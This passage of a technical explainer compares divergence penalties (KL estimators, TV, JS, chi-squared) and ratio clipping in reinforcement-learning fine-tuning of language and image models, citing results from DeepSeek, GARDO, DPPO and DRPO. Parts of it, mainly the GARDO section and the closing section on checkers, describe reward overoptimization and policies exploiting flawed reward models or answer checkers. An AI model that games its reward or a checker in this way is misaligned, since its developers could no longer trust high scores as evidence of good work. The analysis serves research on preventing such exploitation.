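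The estimators did differ when used to train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The K3 loss reduced KL very little, while the correct per-token gradient reduced it steadily and the full-sequence gradient reduced it faster.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared K1 and K3, each placed in the reward or in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β between 0.05 and 1, and checked each answer automatically.

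| Penalty | Correct gradient for KL? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | yes | stable |
| K1 in the loss | no, zero on average | often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | no | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | no, per-token forward KL | stable |

Training collapses with K3 in the reward because the code subtracts a large penalty whenever the policy samples a token it has already suppressed, which makes the token even less likely. At a ratio of 1/1,000, K3 is about 992. On average, the penalty's gradient equals that of KL minus forward KL, so training partly pushes forward KL up.

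K1 in the reward performed better than K3 in the loss, the other stable version. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were on average 6.2% higher in relative terms on two mathematics tests, and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the corresponding gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. Shah and colleagues also found that putting K3 in both the reward and the loss, which cancels the error, beat K3 in the loss alone.

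These experiments are good evidence that the implementation matters. But they used an answer checker, which left little reward-model error to exploit, so they don't measure how well a penalty protects against overrated responses. Lower values of β generally gave higher scores, and in a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training with no penalty worked best.

*EMA Policy Gradient* reaches a different conclusion about placement. It argues that when responses are long and rewards are reliable, penalizing each token for divergence at later tokens doesn't help, and it recommends a correct per-token KL in the loss. Its method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics olympiad benchmark from 50.8% to 53.9%. The method also replaced the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's recent weights, so the gain isn't due to per-token KL alone. When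 the reward model is unreliable, the argument doesn't apply, and the table above gives a reason to prefer the full-sequence penalty.

### DeepSeek's correction

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports changing the K3 term in its own GRPO training. It multiplies K3 by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the samples. Before the first update this factor equals 1, but it still has a gradient. By the product rule,

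∇[(π/π_old) · K3] = (π/π_old) · (K3 + 1 − 1/ρ) · ∇log π = (π/π_old) · log ρ · ∇log π.

The 1/ρ terms cancel, leaving the correct per-token multiplier for KL. DeepSeek made the change because the original K3 gives unbounded weight to suppressed tokens, those sampled tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference. DeepSeek found that the resulting noisy updates accumulated and made training unstable. The correction also restores the growing pull on raised tokens, although that wasn't the stated reason. Each token still carries only its own log-ratio, so the problem with long strings remains.

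DeepSeek also guards against rare tokens by excluding the least likely ones at each step when it samples during training. It applies the same exclusions when computing the updates. A string of tokens that each had a one-in-24,000 probability would probably never appear in these samples, so training couldn't directly reinforce it. A strange response made of individually plausible tokens could still appear.

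### Good answers can also be rare

A weak penalty may be useful when the reference policy is poor. If a model solves a hard problem only once in a million attempts, a strong penalty on rare responses also discourages the correct solution.

This is a serious objection to χ² but a much weaker one to KL. In the earlier example, at β = 0.05, the χ² optimum gives such a solution only 11 times in a million, while the KL optimum gives it 99.8% of the time.

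A KL penalty would limit a solution that starts at one-in-a-trillion probability to about 0.05%, while a JS penalty would let it rise to nearly 100%. But a policy that samples a few million responses would almost certainly never find that solution, and the penalty matters only after training starts to reinforce a response. Once a good answer is common enough to appear in samples, KL with a modest β usually leaves room for its probability to grow. Exploration therefore depends more on sampling, easier practice problems and partial rewards than on a bounded divergence.

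### KL can slow learning

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that the reference is usually worse than the policy that training is meant to produce, and that a constant pull toward it needlessly slows training on responses that the reward model scores correctly. Their method applies the KL penalty only to the images whose scores look least trustworthy, about 10% of each batch. These are the images that rank much higher within the batch under the training reward than under two other reward models.

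The experiments used image generators, mainly Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One reward measured whether an image contained the requested text, and another (GenEval) measured whether it showed the requested objects, colors and positions. The table also gives quality scores from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training.

| Method | Text reward | Quality after text training | GenEval reward | Quality after GenEval training |
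|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| KL on all samples | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The rows within each task had the same number of training steps. Without a penalty, the generator earned high rewards while image quality fell, which is overoptimization. A KL penalty prevented this but slowed the rise in reward. GARDO kept most of the reward gains and most of the image quality, though on the GenEval task its quality score ended below the reference's, and much of its advantage there came from a separate bonus for varied images.

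The same trade-off appeared with a rare skill. He et al. trained the generator to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it for ten, which the reference model drew correctly only 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 9% with a KL coefficient of 0.04, 27% with 0.01 and 28% with no penalty. GARDO reached 38%. So a strong KL penalty suppressed a useful skill, but reducing the coefficient recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the penalty, without changing the divergence.

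GARDO uses a KL coefficient of 0.04, four times that of the ordinary KL run in the table, and concentrates it on suspicious samples, so it isn't really an example of a weak penalty. Identifying those samples depends on having other reward models that don't share the training reward's mistakes. The results also come from images, and penalizing the same 10% of samples may not be enough for text.

GARDO also periodically resets the reference to the current policy, which loosens the penalty further. If the KL optimum, which is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), becomes the new reference, the next optimum is proportional to π_ref · e^(2r/β). Relative to the original model, two full rounds are equivalent to halving β, and ten rounds are equivalent to dividing it by ten.

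### Ratio clipping and total variation limits

PPO and GRPO also use ratio clipping as a safeguard, which limits each update rather than the total departure from the reference. It compares the policy π with μ, the recent policy that generated the samples. Once the ratio π/μ for a sampled token leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.28 in the direction the reward favors, the code stops pushing it further.

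In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that clipping restricts the wrong tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, which is outside the clipping range, but moves only about 1% of the total probability. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19%, but clipping allows it because the ratio is 0.81. Their method, DPPO, blocks further movement when the sampled token's probability has shifted by more than a fixed amount. If all other tokens are grouped together, this shift equals the TV.

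On mathematics problems, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO. In a separate test, removing the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1 also sped up learning. Qi and colleagues traced training collapses in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to at most 0.5% of updates. These updates lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5, so they involved common tokens, not rare ones. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPPO still applies the same threshold at every position in a response.

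Noise is one reason to prefer TV here. The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, and for rare tokens a tiny difference can produce a large ratio between them. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from one 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 0.01 or less, so the problem is not negligible.

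Noise is a stronger reason to avoid χ² than to avoid KL. If an error doubles a token's ratio, the χ² multiplier roughly doubles, while KL's log-ratio rises by only 0.69. For a token that has become 100,000 times more likely than under the reference, the log-ratio would rise from 11.5 to 12.2. Developers can also reduce sampling noise without weakening the penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient*, for example, computes KL exactly for the most likely tokens and samples only from the rest.

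Yao and colleagues also make a case based on steady gradients. An earlier method replaces clipping with a smooth penalty resembling χ², whose effect on an update has no limit as μ approaches zero. Their version, DRPO, multiplies each update that moves away from μ by

1 − |π − μ|/δ.

The multiplier falls gradually, reaches zero when the shift equals δ and reverses the update beyond that, but it never goes below 1 − 1/δ. Across six training setups, DRPO matched or exceeded the accuracy of the best method it was compared with. Training with no limit worked well in some setups but lowered accuracy in three of the six.

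However, ordinary TV and KL penalties both did worse than DRPO. The gradient of a TV penalty on a sampled token is the same size whether the token's probability has shifted by 0.001 or by 0.5. A penalty with a maximum value therefore doesn't necessarily train well, and Yao and colleagues conclude that the form of the gradient matters more than the name of the divergence. There is also some doubt about how strong their limit was, because the paper gives δ as 12.5, although a probability can't shift by more than 1. If δ were 12.5, the multiplier would always stay between 0.92 and 1.08 and never reverse an update. If 12.5 is actually the factor 1/(2δ) in the loss, δ is 0.04.

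*Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) also raises the concern that clipping affects rare tokens most, but it limits updates differently. It approximates JS divergence with the variance of π/μ. Since that ratio averages 1 under μ, its variance is exactly the χ² divergence, so the approximation replaces a bounded divergence with an unbounded one. The two are close for small updates but differ greatly when a rare token becomes common.

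### Small updates can add up

None of these update limits prevents a large total departure from the reference, because μ moves with the policy. Suppose each round of training may shift a token's probability by at most 0.15. A token could go from one in a million to more than half in four rounds, and from one in 10^90 in the same four. Ratio clipping slows rare tokens more, but it doesn't stop them either. If it held exactly at 1.28, the same token would need 54 rounds starting from one in a million and 837 starting from one in 10^90.

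The limit also applies to each token separately, so a shift of 0.15 at each position of a 300-token response can move nearly all of the probability over whole responses in a single round.

The theory behind update limits has a different purpose, which is to show that keeping TV small makes an estimate of the improvement in average reward trustworthy. Qi and colleagues prove that average reward improves by at least this estimate, which is computed from the old samples, minus 4 times the largest absolute reward times the expected sum of the per-token TVs. But this is the reward used in training, so if a reward model supplies it, keeping TV small helps the policy raise that model's score reliably, including by overoptimization.

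Their own RLHF test illustrates the difficulty. With a learned reward model, DPPO reached higher scores than GRPO, and faster, but a higher score alone can't show whether the responses improved. One of the resulting models had a length-corrected win rate of 80.9% on a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0. That result is reassuring about ordinary prompts but, as with the benchmarks discussed earlier, not about rare responses.

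A developer can use a TV limit on each update and still penalize KL divergence from the original model. The evidence for DPPO and DRPO supports replacing ratio clipping but gives little reason to replace the KL penalty with a TV penalty.

### When the reward can be checked

A weak penalty on rare responses is safer when a program can verify the answer. If only correct solutions earn the reward, a rare response that scores highly is one the developer wants. This probably explains why DeepSeek found that a weak KL penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics, while other domains benefit from different penalty strengths. For general tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a model to grade responses, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the developer wants the response.

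The check also has to cover everything that matters. GARDO's text reward is a kind of automatic check, and the generator satisfied it with noisy images and blurred backgrounds. DeepSeek adds rewards for consistent language and penalties for length to its reasoning tasks, because a response can reach the correct final answer and still mix languages or run too long.

Even a flawed checker avoids one problem with reward models, which can give an exploit an absurdly high score. If every accepted response earns exactly 1, an exploit can't outscore a correct solution. Under KL, JS or forward KL, responses with equal scores have equal density ratios at the optimum, so they keep the relative proportions they had under the reference. (TV doesn't determine how probability is divided between tied responses.) If the reference solves a problem 10% of the time and finds an exploit once in a million attempts,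 the exploit ends up with about 0.001% of the policy's probability.

On a hard problem, the exploit can be more common than a real solution. Suppose the reference finds the exploit once in a million attempts but a real solution only once in a billion. With JS at β = 0.1, nearly all of the trained model's responses are accepted ones, and 99.9% of those are exploits. KL at the same β keeps the exploit to about 2% of responses. A mistake in the checker therefore does the most damage on the problems where a model most needs freedom to explore.
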